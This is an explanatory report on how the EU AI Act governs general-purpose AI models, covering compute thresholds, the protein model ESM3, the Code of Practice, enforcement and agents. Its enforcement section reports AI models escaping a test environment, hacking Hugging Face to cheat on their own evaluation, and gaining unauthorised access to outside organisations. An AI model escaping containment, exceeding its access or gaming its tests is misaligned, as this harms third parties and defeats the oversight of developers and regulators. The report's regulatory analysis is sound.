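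Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when someone uses it. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps often produce a better answer. Caputo argues that a limit on training compute may therefore miss the real source of new abilities, unless regulators stretch the law's wording considerably. He connects this to signs that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains, which other experts disputed at the time. His argument about reasoning does not depend on that dispute, because the same model can perform very differently depending on how long the user lets it run.

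Supporters of the compute threshold reply that it is only a first filter. A provider knows the compute figure before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. Checking the figure takes little more than records of chips and hours. The Commission needs a method that takes little staff time, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The threshold also excludes most small developers and focuses on companies that can afford huge training runs, which can usually afford compliance as well.

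That is a convincing reason to use compute to decide which models to examine first. It also favours a fairly low threshold, because a missed model may do serious harm, whereas a provider whose model is covered by mistake can contest the classification. The provider must still comply in the meantime, which could be costly for a small company.

But a compute threshold is a first filter that needs a second stage, and the EU's second stage is underdeveloped. The Commission has postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk and has few people to search for capable models below the threshold. Caputo expects the 10²⁵ figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff officials have. The distillation example shows how much they could miss by relying on it alone.

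### ESM3, a specialised model with possible dangers

A model can also fall outside the second stage, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, May 2026) examines a model that designs proteins. ESM3 works with a protein's chain of amino acids, its three-dimensional structure and its biological function. Users supply what they know about the protein they want, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can try out thousands of variants on a computer much faster than in a laboratory, which could help them develop vaccines and treatments.

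The same abilities could help someone develop a biological weapon. ESM3 comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger ones only through an online service with safety filters, but anyone can download an open version of the smallest and run it on their own machine. Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on this open version.

They divided a biological attack into seven steps, starting with forming the intention and ending with releasing the agent. Based on the model's documentation, they concluded that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world danger.

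The disagreement is partly about how the steps combine. An attack succeeds only if every step does. In an invented example with seven independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the attack would have a 0.8% chance. Raising four of the steps to 70% would raise the total to 3%, nearly four times as much. But if one of the other three steps, such as obtaining materials or a laboratory, is almost impossible, the total stays close to zero however capable the software is. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their chain combines such practical obstacles into a single step and that their ratings are subjective and not based on experiments. Their analysis is a good reason to require a risk assessment of ESM3, but it does not establish that the model is dangerous.

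The Act probably does not require that assessment. ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, and other software can easily build on it. It can generate new proteins, predict their structure and label their functions. But all these tasks concern proteins, and the Act does not specify whether variety within one field amounts to "significant generality". The Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 is excluded, since it produces amino acid sequences and coordinates rather than human language. They also list models of weather or physical systems as examples outside the definition.

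Yet lawmakers did consider biological dangers. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, and Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. Both are relevant to ESM3 only if it first counts as a general-purpose model.

The smallest version may also fall short of the compute threshold. Qureshi and colleagues write that even this version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold for general-purpose models. That is hard to reconcile with the 771 billion training tokens they report. By the formula above, one pass through that data would take only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, so reaching the reported figure would take about 165 passes. The version with 98 billion parameters would need between two and three, so the figure is almost certainly for that version. If so, the version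 that anyone can download probably fails both parts of the Commission's test.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "generality" more broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and designate it.
- It could revise its guidelines to drop the language requirement or to include models that do many tasks within one specialised field.
- Lawmakers could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
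- The EU could add biological models to its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, or regulate them through its planned biotechnology law.

They regard designation as the easiest short-term step and would also like the Commission to revise the guidelines. The Commission could designate ESM3 under the present guidelines, which allow exceptions to the compute and language test. It would then have to explain why several tasks in protein science count as a wide range, and the same reasoning might extend the rules to many harmless scientific models. Amending the Act would take longer but would fit the problem better, because ESM3 may be dangerous for reasons unrelated to its generality. The same was true of the drug-discovery model that researchers used to design toxic molecules. Export controls would not address misuse by people within the EU.

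### Whether the category fits a risk-based law

Carey notes that some scholars think the general-purpose category conflicts with the Act's risk-based logic. They argue that the probability and severity of harm depend on how people use a system, and a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Its systemic risk consists of possible effects on a whole market or society, which nobody can quantify the way they might a hiring tool's errors. A rule for models also singles out a technology, although risk-based law is supposed to treat technologies with equivalent effects alike. And the compute threshold was a political compromise based on little evidence about harm.

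The criticism of the threshold is largely right, but the category itself is easier to defend. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that the category widens the risk-based approach without abandoning it. Systemic risks are by nature not confined to one use, so a law that covered only separate uses would miss them. The paper also compares the chapter with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which sets basic duties for all platforms and heavier ones for the very largest. The heavier duties for models likewise fall on a few companies and benefit everyone who builds on their models.

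Lawmakers also relied on judgement, rather than calculated probabilities, to choose the uses on the high-risk list. If relying on a rough indicator of danger made the rules for models incompatible with risk-based law, much of the rest of the Act would be incompatible too. The definition of systemic risk also covers likelihood to some extent, since it refers to "reasonably foreseeable" harm. The Commission could answer much of the remaining criticism by adding capability benchmarks to the compute threshold, as Article 51 allows.

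Carey instead argues that the term "systemic risk" creates more uncertainty than it removes. In finance, it means that one institution's failure can bring down others connected to it, as in the 2008 crisis. In the AI Act, it also covers harm that arises when models interact with society, such as damage to democracy or deeper inequality, where causes are much harder to trace. The definition compares models with the most advanced ones at the time, so it offers no stable point of reference. Annex XIII does not specify how much weight each criterion carries or whether the list is complete. The Act also has only two categories, models with systemic risk and models without it.

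Carey uses EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets to illustrate the danger of writing unsettled science into law. Lawmakers wanted small fish to escape so that stocks could recover. Scientists later questioned catching the larger fish, because this removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring.

The example also supports using a flexible term, because a precise rule turned out to rest on doubtful science and a fixed list of AI dangers could prove just as flawed over time. Much of the uncertainty comes from the technology and would exist whatever wording lawmakers had chosen. Most providers can at least use the compute figure to tell whether they must notify the Commission.

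Carey also objects that using the figure wrongly treats models below it as posing no systemic risk, and gives the example of a smaller model built into critical infrastructure. But the Commission can designate general-purpose models of any size as posing systemic risk. If the smaller model controlled the safety of a power grid, the finished system would also normally be high-risk because of its use.

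Carey is more convincing about what happens after classification. The definition does not specify which dangers a provider should look for, and the Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice that model providers helped to write. Carey also finds a gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems. The provider of a model with systemic risk has extensive duties, but the provider of a chatbot built on that model may have only transparency duties unless the chatbot's use is on the high-risk list, even though people encounter the model's dangers through the chatbot.

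Recital 97 narrows this gap, because the model's provider keeps its duties when the model becomes part of a system. The 2026 amendments narrow it a little further. When the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the models, is now the sole supervisor of most such systems. One authority can then trace a risk from the model to the system, although the change adds no duty to assess systemic risk in the system itself.

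## What providers of general-purpose models must do, compared with providers of high-risk systems

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

Both articles have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

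### What every provider must document and publish

Article 53 contains four duties:

- The provider keeps a technical file on how it trained and tested the model, and hands it to the authorities on request.
- It gives "downstream" companies, which build products on the model, enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
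- It publishes a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

EU law generally lets companies copy lawfully accessible text and images for data mining unless the owner has opted out, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. The provider's copyright policy must include a way to find and obey these notices.

A provider need not keep the technical file or write the downstream documentation if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use. The copyright duty still applies, as *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms, and so does the duty to provide a training summary. This distinction makes sense because anyone can examine published parameters, but they reveal little about whose work the developer copied. Models with systemic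 risk are not exempt.

Article 53 requires much less of providers than the rules for high-risk systems do. Providers must record their test results, but the article sets no minimum level of accuracy or fairness. The model also needs no conformity assessment or CE marking. A company could sell a mid-sized language model that did badly in its tests, as long as the model's documentation reported the results.

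Even so, compliance has been uneven. Many developers published only a training summary with little detail or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an August 2026 interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

### What Article 55 adds for models with systemic risk

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

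Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk may remain. In EU product law, harmonised standards usually supply such details. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models. It instead refers providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it describes as a practical tool comparable to a standard. But only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. A company that follows the Code can use that as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office could still find a breach.

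Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others contributed. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

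Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European companies Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and as of January 2026 the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. Companies that do not sign must still obey Articles 53 and 55 and show the Commission their compliance by other adequate means.

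The important change in 2026 was that the Commission gained the power to fine providers. It also began publishing more detailed material on how to apply the Code.

### The Code's safety process, step by step

A provider that signs the safety chapter starts by writing a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risk across its models. It then takes each model through the same process before releasing it or making a major update.

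The company starts by identifying the model's risks. The Code specifies four that every signatory must examine:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model could help somebody make or use one.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could make large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems possible.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people, or of a few people with great power.
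- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model reliably.

The company must look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. It considers what the model can do, what it tends to do, and which tools and access it will have. For each risk it writes scenarios, for example one in which a criminal group uses the model to break into a hospital's network.

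The company then analyses each risk. It might run benchmarks, hire experts to attack the model's safeguards, and carry out an uplift study, which measures how much the model helps people do something harmful. In a hypothetical study, 12 of 40 novices break into a practice network with the model's help, compared with 4 of 40 who have only a search engine, so the model triples the success rate. The company combines such results with incident records and expert opinion to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

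A signatory must normally have independent outsiders evaluate the model too. It can skip this if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a large loophole if qualified evaluators remain scarce or if nobody agrees on what qualifies them. The AI Office held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

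Next, the company compares the estimated risk with the acceptance criteria it had already set in its framework. These criteria must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. For instance, the company might commit that if a model more than doubles novices' success rate, it will release the model only with safeguards that bring the rate back below twice the original. The model in the example tripled the rate, so it needs safeguards.

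The company could train the model to refuse such requests, watch for suspicious accounts, or give the strongest version only to customers whose identity it has checked. It must also protect the model's parameters, because anyone who stole them could remove the refusals. After adding safeguards, it repeats the analysis, and it may release the model only when it judges every identified risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must add more safeguards, delay the release, or cancel it.

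By the time of release, the company sends the AI Office a model report that describes the tests and explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must publish summaries only if the model may be riskier than comparable ones already available in the EU, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outside researchers therefore often cannot check whether a company applied its own criteria correctly.

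After release, providers continue to test the model and monitor how people use it. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A provider has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

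Signatories to the Code must assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking independently that the process works. This measure needs clarification more than the Code's two related measures, on resources and risk culture, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for providers.

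### How this compares with Article 9

The provider of a high-risk system follows a similar cycle under Article 9. The table compares the two regimes.

| | High-risk system (Article 9) | Model with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider assesses | The finished system in its intended use and foreseeable misuse | The model's capabilities and tendencies, whatever its stated use |
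| Against which harms | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | The Code's four specified risks and any other systemic risks the provider identifies |
| Who sets the acceptable level | The provider | The provider, in criteria written in advance |
| Who checks | The provider itself for most listed uses, an outside body for many regulated products, and national authorities | The provider, external evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office |
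| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The same |

The biggest difference is in the risks each provider has to anticipate. The maker of the CV-ranking tool has to consider how employers using it might treat applicants unfairly. The developer of a general-purpose model has to consider what the most dangerous of its millions of users could do with it, and what the model might do without being told to. The developer can leave ordinary unfairness in hiring largely to the companies that build hiring tools, unless the effect is large enough to count as systemic.

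The AI Office alone enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would serve as their single contact point, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The missing definition of acceptable risk

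Neither regime puts a number on acceptable risk. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) make the lack of a number their main criticism of AI regulation in Europe and elsewhere. They contrast it with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). Because of this limit, aircraft makers know what they have to prove and regulators know when to refuse approval.

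Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and define the conditions in which the system must meet it. They think a company should not make this decision because it is a value judgement. A statistical test would then calculate an upper limit on the system's actual failure rate. The test they favour makes many small random changes to an input, such as a camera image, records the system's confidence in its most plausible wrong answer after each change, and estimates from this how often the system would choose a wrong answer.

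The tester does not need to see inside the system. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could also calculate the exact failure rate, the estimates were off by less than 1%. The estimates took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact calculation.

For a specific-purpose system, a public authority can often set a numerical threshold. It could require a CV-ranking tool to miss no more than 25% of suitable applicants in any group. The tool in the earlier example would fail because it missed 35% of suitable women. The Act leaves that threshold to the company, even though the task is clear enough for an authority to set one.

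Fixed numbers are harder to set for general-purpose models, and there is a serious argument that they would be premature. One problem is the amount of testing they would require. If a model fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% after about 3/p trials, so a tester needs about that many trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. Showing that a model fails less than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 trials, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. Each trial would have to resemble a real attempt to cause harm.

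Attackers also do not choose their requests at random. If a model refuses 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, someone who tries 1,000 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Levy and Perl cite an experiment in which small wording changes made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. Their own method covers only a system's internal errors and excludes deliberate attacks, which are central to the weapons and cyber risks in the Code.

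Writing a number into the rules too early could therefore give false assurance, or push companies to optimise for one poor test. The Code's drafters moved away from numbers for a similar reason, to keep the Code flexible. Their third draft, in March 2025, dropped key performance indicators and gave providers more room to choose their methods. Signatories instead accept that they will often have to match the best available practice, a standard that rises as testing improves.

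This is a good argument against a single failure rate for an entire model, but a weaker one for letting each company decide how much danger is acceptable. Two companies could get the same result from the same uplift study, make opposite decisions and both comply with the Code. Writing the criteria down in advance makes it harder for a company to loosen them just before a profitable release, but the company can still revise its framework before the next model. The AI Office could narrow these differences by challenging criteria that are much looser than those of other providers, but it would need to see the evidence behind them and have staff who can judge it.

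### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers had duties under the Act for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

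The maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's approach had been very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the training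 summary or had ignored informal questions.

The AI Office opened channels to learn of problems without waiting for a company to report its own. Members of the public can file complaints, downstream companies can report a model provider that withholds information, and insiders can blow the whistle confidentially.

By then it already had a difficult case. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. Stan reported at the time that they had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

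Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, but Benifei's complaint would still apply if OpenAI did so after the post was published.

Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews. The Act's Scientific Panel, made up of independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June, contributed questions. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it affected the EU and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular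 meeting*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that the Commission had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December, the Commission had announced no proceedings or fines.

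A case would test how far the Act applies to a company's internal research. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covered the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The wording partly supports both sides. Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that come from a model's development, which would mean little if the duty began only at release. But the exemption is broad, and a court may hesitate to read a general duty as overriding it. The Commission would have an easier case if a model involved was already on the market, because the testing exemption ends at that point. If the lawyers are right, a model can attack another company's servers before the main European rules on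 loss of control apply to it.

Other critics object to the pace. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast changes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his remarks and a New York Times estimate that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people in late September. Its evaluation unit had 36 two months earlier. Sending formal requests within three weeks of gaining the power was not slow, but checking the answers will take much longer because a small team must examine safety claims from companies that know far more about their own models than it does.

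In an open letter in November, three policy organisations, two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify figures such as training compute and test results. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing, and under the Act the Commission can hire independent experts to evaluate a model.

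## What happens when one general model serves many uses

Most companies that use general-purpose AI build a product around a model that a developer has already trained, which they either download or pay to access. The AI Act makes the developer responsible for the model and the company that builds the product responsible for the system.

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells access to it online. A bookshop uses it for a help chatbot on its website. A recruitment software firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants and sells the tool to employers. A clinic builds an assistant that asks arriving patients what is wrong and decides who needs attention first. All three send text to the same model and get text back, but their legal positions differ:

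| | Bookshop's help chatbot | Applicant-ranking tool | Clinic's triage assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the system | The bookshop | The software firm | The clinic |
| Deployer | The bookshop | The employers | The clinic |
| Risk level | Limited | High | High |
| Rules apply from | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for some medical devices |

### What each company must do

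The developer is the provider of the model but not of any of the three systems built on it. It has the duties of every model provider and, because the model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the duties for systemic risk. Article 53 requires it to give all three customers the same kind of documentation about the model's abilities and limits, even if it doesn't know what they are building.

The bookshop is both provider and deployer, because a company that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider. If it had bought a finished chatbot, the seller would be the provider. The bookshop's main duty, under Article 50, is to make sure customers can know they are dealing with a machine. That article is already in effect, as Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, while penalties under the high-risk rules are on hold. The Act does not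 require the bookshop to measure how often the chatbot gets a delivery date wrong.

The recruitment firm must meet every requirement for high-risk systems, as if it had trained a small scoring model of its own. It needs the developer's documentation to write its technical file and its instructions for employers, who must then follow those instructions. As deployers, the employers' duties include telling the people affected that they use AI and assigning competent staff to oversee the system, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Information therefore passes from the developer to the firm, then to the employer, and then to the applicant. Some also passes from the employer back to the firm, since an employer that discovers a serious incident must inform the firm.

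Whether the clinic's assistant is high-risk depends on what it does. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, an emergency triage system that is a medical device is high-risk through Annex I if EU law requires an outside body to assess it, while other emergency triage systems are high-risk through Annex III. The draft's examples of the second kind include software that ranks patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically, and a chatbot that judges how urgent a message to a mental health crisis service is. Software that only schedules appointments is not high-risk under the triage heading.

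If the clinic's assistant both books appointments and picks out emergencies, the entire system is high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke's reading of the draft. Because the clinic built the assistant itself, it has to do the compliance work of a software manufacturer, including the technical file and the conformity assessment. A clinic that bought the same assistant would have only a deployer's duties, which gives small organisations a strong reason to buy rather than build.

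### When a general chatbot counts as high-risk

Each of these customers built a product for a specific purpose, but many people use a general chatbot directly. A recruiter can paste 40 CVs into one and ask for the best five, without any hiring software.

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, such a chatbot is high-risk if the provider's contracts, usage policies, advertisements and other materials offer it for almost any task without consistently excluding high-risk uses. The Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. As with the ranking tool, excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider promotes it elsewhere.

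In 2021 the Council proposed treating general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose. The Commission now proposes nearly the opposite for broadly marketed systems.

The paragraph also determines who has to comply when the recruiter pastes in those CVs. If the chatbot is high-risk, its provider has the provider's duties and the recruiter's employer has a deployer's duties. If the provider has properly excluded recruitment, the chatbot is not high-risk, but the employer may take on the provider's duties by giving it a new purpose. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, starts from the view that users of tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot define the purpose and so are responsible for compliance. It finds that paragraph 12 complicates this view because it effectively creates a presumption that broadly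 marketed tools are intended for high-risk uses. Many providers will struggle to rebut that presumption because they advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or decisions in public administration.

The ranking tool needed a test set of job applications that experienced recruiters had marked. If the presumption applied to a general chatbot, its provider would need something similar for every listed use it had failed to exclude, including grading students, assessing creditworthiness and weighing evidence in criminal cases. Most providers would rather rewrite their sales material than do that much work. Paragraph 12 would therefore probably lead to more consistent exclusions and fewer advertisements that show a chatbot choosing between job candidates.

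Hogan Lovells, another law firm, called the paragraph "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules. BSA, a software trade association, asked the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses, so that only the intended purpose would count. In later comments, on 7 September, BSA (2026) complained that the draft abandons the risk-based approach and treats general-purpose systems as high-risk if any potential high-risk use "is not prevented".

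That overstates what the draft requires. Under paragraph 12, a provider must consistently exclude high-risk uses in what it publishes, not make them technically impossible. But BSA has a good legal point about the disputed sentence. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. The draft explains this distinction two paragraphs earlier, then treats foreseeability as a sign of intention. Deleting the sentence would make the paragraph easier to defend in court and change little in practice, because the rule about broad presentation would remain.

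The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, asked for clearer interpretations and warned that several examples could lead authorities to apply the Act inconsistently, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

Nobody yet knows whether the Commission will keep paragraph 12 in the final text. It extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, and had not published a final text by early December. National authorities are likely to start from the final text even though it will not bind them.

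A chatbot can also come under stricter rules simply because many people use it. On 31 August 2026, the EU added ChatGPT to its list of very large services under the Digital Services Act (*ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, The Straits Times, 2026). The list covers services with more than 45 million monthly users. OpenAI has four months to comply with duties to assess and reduce risks involving illegal content, users' well-being and public security. These duties apply whatever purpose OpenAI states for ChatGPT, but they do not include testing how well it ranks job applicants.

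### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act moves a provider's duties to another company in three situations:

- **Rebranding.** A staffing agency puts its own name on the recruitment firm's ranking tool. The agency and the firm can agree in their contract to divide the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification.** An employer retrains the ranking tool on its own past hires. The change counts as substantial if the original conformity assessment did not plan for it and it affects whether the tool meets the requirements.
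- **A new purpose.** A bookshop that bought its help chatbot from a software company has it sort applications for Christmas jobs. The chatbot was not high-risk before, and now it is.

Data Protection Report points out that customers generally can't modify an off-the-shelf tool with a specific function, so employers will seldom trigger the second rule by accident. The third is much easier to trigger. The bookshop's manager needs no technical skill to do it and may not realise that the shop is now legally responsible for risk management, a technical file, accuracy tests and registration in the EU database.

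Under Article 25, the original provider must cooperate with the new provider, hand over the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. These duties don't apply if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption combines badly with paragraph 12. A chatbot company that consistently excludes recruitment avoids high-risk status and also owes no documentation to a customer who ignores the exclusion. The bookshop would then have all of a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

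The exclusion is still fair to a company that has honestly warned its customers, and it gives the bookshop a good reason to stop. It is harder to defend when the company can see that thousands of customers are ranking applicants and keeps collecting their subscriptions. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could require providers to take reasonable steps to enforce their exclusions before relying on them.

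### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Article 25 covers systems, but a customer can also change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it on the customer's own examples. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggested that the customer becomes a model provider when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

Suppose the recruitment firm fine-tunes the developer's model with 3 × 10²² FLOP. The original took 3 × 10²⁵, so the firm has used

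(3 × 10²²) / (3 × 10²⁵) = 0.001

or 0.1% of the original compute. The threshold is a third of 3 × 10²⁵, which is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the firm would have to do 333 times as much training to reach it. It remains the provider of its ranking tool but does not become the provider of a model.

Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. A customer that cannot find out or estimate the figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not. The firm's compute is below both figures.

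For a recruitment firm, 3 × 10²² FLOP is a huge amount of training. If the model has 100 billion parameters, that is enough to train it on 50 billion tokens, or about 50 million CVs of 1,000 tokens each. A hundred H100 chips running at half their peak speed would take a week to do this, and more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule is therefore aimed at companies with large computing budgets. A company that downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and trained it further with another 10²⁴ would become a provider, because it would have used half the original compute. Its documentation and copyright duties would cover only its own modification, including any new training data.

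A high compute threshold spares thousands of small businesses from writing documentation for models they barely changed. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 CVs would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one five-millionth of the original training compute, and could still teach it to mark down anyone with a career break. A similar amount of training could also weaken a model's refusals.

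This matters little for the ranking tool, because the firm has to test the finished system regardless of how the firm built it. The rules leave a gap when a company releases only a modified model, not a product. If the modification falls below the one-third compute threshold, the company has no duties as a model provider, and the original developer ran its safety tests on the unmodified version. A better test would consider both compute and the modification's purpose or effect, such as whether it removed safeguards that the developer relied on in its risk assessment.

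### How the Act classifies AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own actions and tools. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, because it usually has an interface. The Act's rules for general-purpose models and its rules for AI systems therefore both apply.

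The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when it decides whether the model has systemic risk, and the Code of Practice asks providers of models with systemic risk to consider how people will use those models in agents. The rules for AI systems also cover agents, including the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The transparency rules apply if an agent deals with people or generates content. An agent is high-risk only if its purpose is high-risk. The Commission calls these views preliminary and is looking for contractors to help it evaluate the safety and security of agents.

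Agents often work in groups. The recruitment firm might use one to collect applications, another to summarise each CV, a third to score the summaries and a fourth to book interviews. On its own, the summarising agent might qualify for the exemption for minor tasks. However, the European Commission's draft extends its rule against splitting up a tool to agents, so those that work together towards one high-risk purpose count as one system. The summaries shape the scores, so the summarising agent is part of the high-risk system. The booking agent can stay outside if it is genuinely separable and feeds nothing into the choice of candidates. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) describes this as a limited carve-out and concludes that modular design offers no way around the rules.

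Horion, a lawyer quoted by Out-Law, welcomed the rule as helpful now that agents are spreading. Horion also said that classification can have consequences further along the supply chain.

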